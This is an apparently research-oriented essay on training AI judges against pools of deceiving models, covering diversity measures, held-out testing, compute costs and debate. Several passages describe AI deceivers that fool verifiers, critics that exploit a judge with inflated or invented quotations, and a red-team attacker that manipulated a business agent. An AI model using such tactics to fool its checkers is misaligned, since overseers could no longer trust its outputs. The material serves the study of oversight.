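The easiest way to measure a pool's variety is to compare the deceivers' texts, as the attack diversity ratio does with distances between text embeddings. But differences in wording matter to a judge only if they affect which lies it catches. Game researchers therefore usually compare results. For a pool of deceivers, this means recording which judges each one fools.

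### Different wording, same opponent

Suppose twenty deceivers all prove false equations by dividing by zero, but each writes in a different style, one like a textbook and another like a student helping a friend. Their embeddings could be far apart. But a judge will catch either all twenty or none, depending on whether it looks for division by zero, so to such judges they are a single opponent.

Two deceivers can also write almost identical answers that affect a judge differently. If one invents a citation and the other changes a digit in a calculation, a judge that only looks up citations catches the first and misses the second. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) distinguishes how game-playing agents behave from how they perform against different opponents, and tries to encourage variety in both.

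Attacks that look different to people can be nearly interchangeable in training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains a defence against jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a language model to comply with harmful requests. With three kinds of harmful example in its training data, the defence rejected 96.58% of attacks on average. With only one kind, it rejected between 96.44% and 98.32%, depending on the kind, and its rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests rose by less than 1.5 percentage points.

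A list of types of deception isn't a reliable guide to useful variety either. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, each aimed at one of 16 types of deception. On generated examples of each type, the probe aimed at that type was among the three best for only 8 of the 16.

### A table of judges and deceivers

Suppose a developer has two judges, one that looks up citations and one that redoes the arithmetic. The table gives invented numbers for the share of each deceiver's lies that each judge catches. In the last row, the developer picks one of the two judges at random for each answer.

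| Judge | Fake citations | Fake citations, reworded | Wrong arithmetic | Both errors in each lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up citations | 90% | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| Redoes arithmetic | 30% | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Even mixture of the two | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% |

The even mixture is the best defence because it catches at least 60% of lies from every deceiver, while any other mixture does worse against one of the first three. The first two columns are identical, so removing the reworded deceiver does not change this result.

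The last deceiver is different, since no mixture of the others has the same catch rates. But it doesn't change the best defence either, because the even mixture already catches 70% of its lies. A new deceiver changes the best defence only if it gets more lies past the current one than the existing pool does.

Duplicates can even do harm when the judge trains on every deceiver equally. If the pool contains only the first three deceivers, two-thirds of the lies have fake citations, because one deceiver is a reworded copy of another. The citation judge then catches 70% of lies on average and the arithmetic judge 50%. Without the copy, both would catch 60%, so the copy alone makes training favour looking up citations.

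The choice of judges also matters. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* reports that image generators that learned to fool one ResNet-50 detector also fooled other ResNet-50 detectors, but didn't reliably fool detectors with a different architecture. With a smaller architecture, generators that fooled one detector fooled others of the same kind only about half the time. So ten judges with the same architecture may give ten nearly identical rows, and could make quite different deceivers look like duplicates.

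Chance can make identical deceivers look different. If a judge catches, on average, 60% of the lies from each of two identical deceivers, and the developer tests it on 100 lies from each, the two measured rates will differ by at least ten percentage points about one time in six.

### Effective diversity and relative population performance

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, wanted a measure that ignores differences with no effect on results, and also ignores agents that merely "lose in new and surprising ways". Their effective diversity starts from an equilibrium mixture of the pool, in which agent $i$ has weight $p_i$. If $\phi_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s payoff against agent $j$, positive for a win and negative for a loss, the measure is

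$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\max(0,\phi_{ij})$$

Effective diversity is a weighted sum of how strongly the agents in a mixture beat one another. For rock, paper and scissors, with a win scored as 1, it is 1/3, and adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change it. If one agent beats all the others, that agent gets all the weight and the effective diversity is zero.

This definition assumes that all agents play the same game against each other, which a judge and a deceiver don't. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines it for two separate pools, but that version still needs a dividing line between winning and losing. If the deceiver's payoff is the share of its lies that get through, no payoff is negative, so $\max(0,\cdot)$ has no effect. In the table above, the formula would then give 40%, the share of lies that get past the best defence. That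 number would rise if the judges got worse, even if variety stayed the same.

Relative population performance, the score that AlphaStar's developers used to compare whole leagues, carries over to judges more easily. With $M(j,d)$ again standing for the share of deceiver $d$'s lies that judge $j$ catches, it is

$$\sum_{j,d} p_j\,q_d\,M(j,d)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the equilibrium mixtures of judges and deceivers. For the table it is 60%, with or without the reworded deceiver and the one that makes both errors. To compare two pools of deceivers, a developer could test both against the same judges and see which pool brings the catch rate lower.

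Both measures can mislead if the pool omits a whole kind of deception. Suppose a deceiver leaves out a condition that a theorem needs, and each judge catches only 10% of its lies. Relative population performance stays at 60% until somebody adds this deceiver to the pool, then falls to 10%. Balduzzi and colleagues warn of the same problem in games, where someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better.

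### Expected cardinality

Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, object that effective diversity counts only the winners, since a weak agent may be good at one unusual task or lead to a stronger agent later. Their measure, expected cardinality, is the average size of a random subset drawn by a determinantal point process, which seldom picks similar items together. A pool of very different deceivers therefore scores high.

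To apply it, a developer lists the share of lies that each deceiver gets past each judge, then calculates how similar these lists are for every pair of deceivers. If $L$ is the resulting table of similarities and $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are its eigenvalues, which measure how far the pool spreads in each independent direction, the expected cardinality is

$$\operatorname{Tr}\big(I-(L+I)^{-1}\big)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{1+\lambda_i}$$

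The rank of the payoff table, which is its number of linearly independent rows, would be a simpler measure, but a tiny difference between deceivers can raise it as much as a large one. Perez Nieves and colleagues give the example of two players who choose rock 99% and 98% of the time and scissors otherwise. Adding the second player can raise the rank by one, although the two play almost identically. Chance errors in measured catch rates would also raise the rank, so a table of near-copies could easily have a high one.

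Expected cardinality handles near-copies better but still gives them some credit. The table shows its value when every deceiver's list is scaled to length 1:

| Pool | Expected cardinality |
|---|---|
| One deceiver | 0.50 |
| Twenty copies of it | 0.95 |
| Two deceivers that fool entirely different judges | 1.00 |
| Twenty deceivers that each fool different judges | 10.00 |

Twenty copies therefore look almost as varied as two deceivers with nothing in common. In the example with two judges, the citation and arithmetic deceivers score 0.98 together. Adding the reworded copy raises the score to 1.14, while adding the deceiver that makes both errors instead raises it to only 1.12. Neither addition would change the best defence. Without scaling, the score depends on the units. The citation and arithmetic deceivers score 0.65 if the developer writes the table in fractions and almost 2 if the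 developer uses percentages.

The measure has been more useful as a training aid in games. Perez Nieves and colleagues rewarded new strategies that raised the measure, and tested this method on the results of matches between 888 AlphaStar agents. Using fewer than 50 of the agents, it produced a mixture that was harder to exploit than those produced by the other methods they tested. So a large league may contain far fewer useful opponents than agents.

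### Exploitability

Exploitability, the gap that researchers use to track fictitious play, measures how much the two sides could gain by changing strategy. For a mixture of judges $J$ and a mixture of deceivers $D$, it is

$$\max_j M(j,D)-\min_d M(J,d)$$

Yao and colleagues split useful variety into two terms: the best judge's catch rate against the pool of deceivers, and the judges' catch rate against the deceiver they catch least often.

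Exploitability depends on which judges and deceivers the maximum and minimum range over. In the example, it is zero if they cover only those in the table, because neither side can do better than 60%. It is 50 percentage points if they also cover the deceiver that omits a condition. In theory the measure includes every possible deceiver, but a developer has to search for the worst one by training exploiters, and this search may not find it.

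Higher variety scores don't guarantee lower exploitability. Yao and colleagues studied the gamescape, the set of results that a pool can achieve by mixing its members. Earlier methods for adding variety, including those of Balduzzi and Perez Nieves, are designed to enlarge it. Yao and colleagues proved that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pool to contain a less exploitable mixture. They point out that rewarding unusual results can teach a player to lose deliberately. A deceiver could similarly earn this reward by getting caught, as long as its pattern of results was unusual.

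Two deceivers can get identical results against the current judges and still use different strategies. One might cite papers that don't exist, while another cites real papers that don't support its claims. If each current judge catches both equally often, a table of those results treats them as duplicates. A later judge that only checks whether a paper exists would catch the first and miss the second.

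Yao and colleagues reward a new strategy for behaving differently from every mixture of the old ones. Enlarging the set of available mixtures can't make the pool's least exploitable mixture more exploitable. In their game experiments, the method produced less exploitable strategies than competing methods did. But their argument depends on a complete description of what each strategy does in every situation, and text embeddings capture far less than that. For judges, a reasonable compromise is to merge deceivers only if they get matching results against many different judges and their lies contain the same kind of error.

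### Spinning tops and the size of the pool

How many deceivers a pool needs depends partly on whether they have different strengths or only different levels of skill. In *Variation in Verification*, one verifier rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from a stronger Qwen model. If every judge found the same deceivers hard to catch, training against the stronger ones would probably be enough. Game theorists call such a consistent ranking transitive. Cyclic games such as rock-paper-scissors have no such ranking, so a player needs practice against every strategy in the cycle.

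In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that many real games combine skill and cycling. Plotted with height as skill and width as the amount of cycling at that level, these games look like spinning tops. Most of the cycles are in the middle because very weak strategies lose to almost everything and very strong ones beat almost everything.

To test this, the researchers created about 1,000 agents per game, mostly by varying how far search programs looked ahead, and included some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mixture of all the agents and made its members the first cluster. Then they removed that cluster and repeated the process on the rest. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and other real games, the largest clusters were at medium skill levels. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget between several areas, the clusters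 kept growing as skill rose.

Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training with pools of different sizes. They started from the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with a strategy that beat the pool on average. With small pools, training went round in cycles, but above a critical size it nearly always reached the strongest strategy. In a purely cyclic game, no pool was large enough. If judging resembles a spinning top, a half-trained judge would need the most varied pool, and a very good one could manage with fewer deceivers. If it resembles Blotto, the pool would have to keep growing.

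The bottom and middle of the spinning top seem plausible for judging. A judge that accepts everything loses to every deceiver, and judges that rely on different tells have different weaknesses. The top is less certain, because it narrows only if judges become good at checking. In the two-style game, a judge that catches 70% of lies by checking needs no other strategy. If checking caught only 30%, an even mixture of the two tells would catch 50%, so even the best defence would need variety.

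The theory behind the spinning top also applies only partly to judging. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, but the proof requires that both players can send each other information through their moves before the result is settled. A judge that reads one answer and gives a verdict cannot do this, so the theorem doesn't guarantee long cycles in that setting. The theorem might apply to a debate in which the judge asks questions.

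*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* reports the spinning-top shape in a game between attacking and defending language models, where the attackers tried to provoke harmful text over several rounds of conversation. This is probably the closest evidence to judging. *JiangJun* (2023) also found the shape in Xiangqi (Chinese chess). But *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that the number of cycles correlated strongly with strength in the AlphaStar data, unlike in games such as Hex. This exception matters because AlphaStar's agents came from training, as a pool of deceivers would, while most of the other agents came from search programs.

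### Leaving out one family of deceivers

None of these measures directly tests whether a judge can handle a kind of deceiver that it has never met. A developer can simulate this with the deceivers already available:

1. Sort the deceivers into families, for example by base model and kind of falsehood, and put any duplicates in the same family.
2. Leave out one family and train a judge on $n$ of the others. Keep the total number of training examples the same for every $n$.
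3. Test the judge on the family left out, and on new answers from the families it trained on.
4. Repeat this with each family left out in turn and with different choices of the $n$ training families, then average the results.
5. Increase $n$ and plot both accuracies.

If variety teaches the judge to check, the two accuracies should approach each other as $n$ grows. In the simple game with several styles, the curve for the missing family would be a step. A judge that memorizes tells would catch none of that family's lies until the number of styles passed the $m/k$ threshold, and 70% of them after that. A gradual rise could just mean that families share some tells, since a judge trained on more families is more likely to have already seen the missing family's tell.

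A detector can score much lower when the test uses families of attack that were left out of its training. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested a detector of malicious instructions hidden in prompts. The detector's accuracy was 100% when the test examples were a random sample of the data, but 75.5% when the researchers withheld three types of attack from training and tested mostly on those. The random sample had the same templates and attack types as the training data, so it couldn't show this weakness.

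But some detectors perform almost as well on attacks they haven't seen. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left each of four families of attack out of training in turn, and its detector still caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the same design in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* to test a classifier of hidden training runs, which averaged 95.2% accuracy on unseen external evasion strategies. A high score alone doesn't show whether the detector learned something general or the families were nearly duplicates.

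Nobody appears to have published a full curve for a judge of truth trained against deceivers. *RH-Detect* (2026) comes fairly close in design, since it trains detectors of reward hacking (behaviour that satisfies a test without doing the intended task) while holding out different data sources in turn. The available curves are for detectors of generated images:

- *D³* (2024) trained detectors on one, two, four and eight generators and tested them on 12 others. Its own detector's accuracy on the unseen generators rose steadily, while its accuracy on a familiar one hardly changed.
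- *UniGADD* (2026) withheld between 3 and 13 generators, with ten random choices for each number. Going from 3 to 13 lowered accuracy on unseen generators by 15 percentage points for its own detector and by 31 for an older one.
- *Community Forensics* found that accuracy kept rising as the number of generators grew, while adding images from a fixed set of generators stopped helping much at about 27,000 images.

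The large gap between the two detectors in *UniGADD* suggests that the training method can matter about as much as the variety. The curve can also fall for some families. For example, extra GANs made the detector in *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* worse on diffusion models. A developer should therefore plot each missing family separately as well as the average.

A detector doesn't always need more families of fakes. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) discusses earlier work with 102 deepfake methods, in which detection improved as the fakes became more varied and numerous. The paper's own detector was trained without deepfakes, on 25,000 real images from varied sources and simple fakes made by blending those images. Its average AUC across several test collections was 91.3%.

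Training on several kinds of lie doesn't always make a judge better. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), probes trained on a mixture of fabrication, exaggeration and omission were not consistently better than probes trained on just one of these. The paper suggests that mixing may blur the signal for a simple probe, so a developer should check whether a larger judge benefits more from the pool before concluding that the pool lacks variety.

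Testing a judge on the family left out of training can also be too easy, because that family has usually never trained against the judge. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers*, detectors became extremely accurate on 25 unseen StyleGAN2 generators. But new generators that trained to fool one of these detectors also fooled others they had not trained against, with no loss of image quality. The finished judge should therefore be tested on the left-out family again, after that family's deceivers have trained against it.

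## What do these methods cost, and what else could the same effort buy?

Training deceivers takes the most effort in nearly all of these methods, and testing the finished judge properly requires even more deceivers. Keeping old deceivers takes almost no effort, but a full league can take several times as much as ordinary co-training. For some purposes, a developer might do better to leave the judge unchanged and train a critic to present arguments to it.

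### A budget for ten rounds

Storing past outputs takes the least effort, because the deceivers have already written them and the developer has already labelled them. Kim and Lee keep the outputs from every round and use only the latest models to generate new ones. They give each round twice the weight of the one before, so the newest round always supplies more than half of the verifier's training data.

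Running stored checkpoints again takes more compute than reusing their saved answers, because the old deceivers have to write new ones, but the new answers can be about questions the judge hasn't seen. Training a deceiver is the largest use of compute, and training several at once multiplies it. A league adds to this by repeatedly resetting its exploiters to their starting point.

An invented budget shows how this adds up. It rests on these assumptions:

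- Training lasts ten rounds. In each round, the judge trains once on 50,000 lies and a fixed set of honest answers.
- A deceiver that starts from the base model writes 500,000 practice answers before it is ready. One that continues from the previous round writes 100,000 to adapt to the new judge.
- With stored outputs, half of the judge's lies come from storage after the first round.
- In the last three rows of the table, every saved deceiver also writes 1,000 new answers per round to test the judge.
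- The league has one main exploiter, which starts over every round, and two league exploiters, which each start over with 25% probability, as in AlphaStar.

| Method | Judge training runs | Deceiver training runs | Practice answers (millions) | Answers for the judge (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest deceiver only | 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Stored outputs | 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
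| Stored checkpoints, run again | 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Three deceivers at once | 10 | 30 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| League | 10 | 30 | 9.6 | 0.7 | 10.3 |

Keeping a history adds almost no work here, and using stored outputs slightly lowers the total number of answers because the newest deceiver has fewer to write for the judge. The league trains deceivers no more often than the method with three deceivers, but it needs twice as many answers because its exploiters keep restarting their training. If a new deceiver needed only 200,000 practice answers, the gap would be much smaller, with 5.3 million answers for the league and 4.0 million for the three deceivers.

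The league's 10.3 million answers would also be enough for 78 rounds with stored outputs, or for ten such rounds and then 17 new deceivers to attack the finished judge. The 78 rounds would need 78 judge training runs, which the table counts without estimating their compute. But training the judge may be a small part of the total. Bukharin and colleagues spent six times as many GPU-hours on each exploiter as on retraining the judge, and in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of Go the ratio was 18 to 1.

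All these numbers would rise if the deceivers could try out drafts, as the attacker in *GPT-Red* does, since most of the text they generated would never reach the judge's training data. The extra text may be worth generating, because in one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker that revised its attack after each try succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

### What large projects have spent

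| Project | Agents trained at once | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 12 | 384 TPUs and about 50,000 processor cores | 44 days |
| TStarBot-X | 9 | 144 GPUs and 13,440 processor cores | 57 days |
| Minimax Exploiter | 2 | 2 GPUs and one machine to run the game | 24 to 100 hours |
| GPT-Red | One attacker and a population of defenders | About as much compute as a production model's reinforcement learning | Not published |

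Vinyals and colleagues trained each of the 12 AlphaStar agents on 32 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) and ran 16,000 matches at a time for each. Nine of the agents were exploiters, so three-quarters of this hardware trained agents that would never play against the public.

In *TStarBot-X*, researchers at Tencent tried to build a similar league. Their system generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and trained on it at 1/30, although it had to learn only one race and one map. They began with a small copy of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two simple early attacks, and the whole league used few types of unit. The exploiters trained on a shortened schedule because matching AlphaStar's number of steps would have taken more than ten days per period.

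Besides changing how exploiters start and restart, the researchers cut the network from AlphaStar's 139 million parameters to 20 million. They wrote rules that pushed the main agent towards obvious responses, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. For the last 15 days, they also penalized agents for departing too far from their own previous versions, which sped up improvement considerably.

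The finished agents won 35 of 36 games against four highly ranked human players. In week-long comparisons on the same hardware, the new mix of exploiters produced a stronger main agent than the small copy of AlphaStar's league did. But much of the saving came from existing human knowledge of StarCraft. For a judge, the equivalent would be building deceivers for known kinds of lie and writing rules to catch them, which would help less with lies nobody has thought of.

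*Minimax Exploiter* reduces the cost of training each exploiter. An exploiter in a game often learns only at the end whether its strategy worked. *Minimax Exploiter* adds a reward during play that is larger when the target expects to do badly:

$$R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\gamma\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The $Q$ term is the target's own estimate of its future reward from the next state if it takes the action with the highest estimated value, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of this term.

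The researchers tested the method in the fighting game For Honor, where an exploiter counted as finished once it won 85% of its duels against the main agent. In 24 hours, their league produced 11 finished exploiters in each of three runs, while leagues with other kinds of exploiter produced nine at most. Their league's best main agent won 80% of its duels against the best main agent from a league with ordinary exploiters. Over 100 hours, the lead in finished exploiters was 16 to 13.

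A deceiver may have less to gain from this method if it writes one answer and receives the judge's score as its reward, because it is already learning from the judge's estimate. The method could be more useful for long arguments if the judge can score them part by part.

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, was expensive to train. The company describes the training as the largest published reinforcement-learning run for safety. But OpenAI can spread the cost over several products, and it has used earlier versions of the attacker to train each production model since GPT-5.2.

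Prompting an ordinary language model to attack takes fewer resources than training an attacker. But in a smaller experiment in *GPT-Red*, defenders became robust faster, and ended up more robust, when their attacker trained alongside them than when it was only prompted, even if the prompted attacker could try out drafts. A full comparison would also have to count the resources used to train the attacker.

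### Costs other than computing power

Every practice answer in the budget needs a ground-truth label, because the deceiver's reward depends on whether its answer is really false. In arithmetic, a program can supply the label with almost no effort. If a person had to spend one minute on each answer, labelling would take about 14 working years of 2,000 hours each with stored outputs, and 86 with the league. Without automatic labels, a developer probably can't train many deceivers. Storing outputs also reduces labelling, because stored answers can be reused with their labels, while new answers from an old checkpoint have to be labelled.

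Training can also waste time on deceivers the judge already beats. Suppose a judge catches 99% of the lies from eight of its ten deceivers. If each round draws 50,000 lies equally from all ten, the judge learns very little from 40,000 of them.

PFSP avoids most of this waste, but it needs up-to-date results for every opponent. In games, measuring those results can take many matches. *TStarBot-X* used about 4 million test matches to compare half of the agents in its league, on top of 25.7 million in training. Judges are easier to test, because any number of them can read the same set of test answers.

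A judge that gets better at catching lies may also reject more correct answers. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 answers are lies and the rest are correct. Training raises the share of lies the judge catches from 70% to 90%, but also raises the share of correct answers it rejects from 1% to 3%. The judge now catches 20 more lies and rejects 198 more correct answers. If its verdicts serve as a reward, the model in training will also learn to avoid the kinds of correct answer the judge tends to reject.

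Finally, a developer who keeps skilled deceivers has to stop other people from using them. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a real vending machine business in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. Storing a deceiver's outputs is less dangerous than storing its checkpoints, because the outputs can't produce new attacks.

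It is harder to restrict access to a deceiver if it is also the useful model, as in the prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues. Sharing one network may also reduce accuracy. The helpful prover got worse towards the end of each round, and the researchers suspect this was because it shared weights with the sneaky one.

### The legibility tax

Training a model to write answers that a judge can check may make it less accurate. On grade-school mathematics, the prover in Kirchner and colleagues' game reached about 60% accuracy, while a model trained only to be correct reached about 80%, a gap known as the legibility tax.

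The more accurate prover solved each problem in several ways, and later in training its text was largely unintelligible. In tests by Kirchner and colleagues, people who had to judge solutions within 45 seconds were slower and less accurate with this prover's solutions than with those it wrote before training. By the end of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as at the start, and far more of them were correct.

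The tax matters when people will use the prover's answers and need to check them, but not when a developer wants only the judge and can discard the prover.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could keep its reasoning separate from the proof it shows the verifier. Kim and Lee went further and used separate models. They trained a solver only to be correct, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions.

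| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. It is less clear whether it made the solutions easier to check, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. They saw the translations become shorter and more structured over the rounds, and the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the second verifier than the first.

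The comparison with the ordinary game may also make the translator look better than it is. That game lost far more accuracy than Kirchner and colleagues' version did, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could partly be because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The translator also takes more compute to run, since two models have to write out every solution.

### A frozen judge and a trained critic

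When Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on a frozen judge's verdicts alone, the model learned to exploit the judge. They also tried a version of debate in which one model learns two roles, a solver that writes a solution and a critic that argues the solution is wrong. The same frozen judge reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

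The training uses no ground-truth labels, which could save more than any of the measures above. For comparison, the researchers trained a third model on the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Quality of the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge after hearing the critic | 74.7% | Held up for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | No judge |

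The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. The researchers measured verdict quality with a correlation between verdicts and truth that falls if the judge accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones.

The gain of two percentage points is modest. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without one. A developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

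The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques, which persuaded the judge, and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but this limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

Even with the limit, the critic often quibbled over the wording of a problem or put its claims in bold and capital letters. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and keeping its verdicts under 50 words, the critic regularly invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for this, and the solver reached nearly the same accuracy as with the stronger judge and no reply.

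Debate takes longer to reach its peak than training on the judge alone. Only about half of each batch trains the solver. Kenton and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Giving the solver and the critic separate weights would double the memory needed. A frozen critic would use fewer resources, but in preliminary runs it did no better than no critic.

Two models that train against each other can also cycle through the same strategies, as the judge and the deceiver do in the two-style game. To check for this, the researchers played saved solvers against slightly earlier and later critics. They found no clear cycles, but the checkpoints were only 5% of the run apart, so they could have missed a longer cycle.

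Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues note that the Wells team's model could already solve most of its problems before training. They think this is why the team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

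That may explain some of the difference. But Kenton and colleagues' critic also exploited the judge until they limited how much it could write, so both experiments suggest that a critic tends to do this unless something prevents it.

### Which problem each method solves

| Method | Problem it is meant to solve | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs | The judge forgets old tricks | A retrained judge |
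| Stored checkpoints | The judge forgets old tricks or memorizes old answers | A retrained judge |
| Several deceivers | The judge relies on one deceiver's tells | A retrained judge |
| League | The judge has weaknesses that its current opponents don't use | A retrained judge and a pool of exploiters |
| Translator | Accurate solutions are hard to check | An accurate solver with checkable answers |
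| Debate with a frozen judge | The solver learns to exploit its judge | A better solver and the same judge |

A frozen judge doesn't learn, so it can't specialize in one critic, but it can't improve from its mistakes either. Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer after training, so their method doesn't produce a judge that is harder to fool. Someone who has to check answers from other people's models would still need such a judge. A developer could also combine the approaches by training a judge against a varied pool of deceivers, then freezing it and using it in debates.

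No published study appears to compare these approaches at an equal budget. Debate took more training steps than its baseline to reach peak accuracy, and AlphaStar's larger leagues trained more agents than its smaller ones. A few experiments hold the budget fixed, but each stays within one family of methods. Examples are Vinitsky and colleagues' test of different numbers of adversaries and the comparison of leagues in *Minimax Exploiter*.
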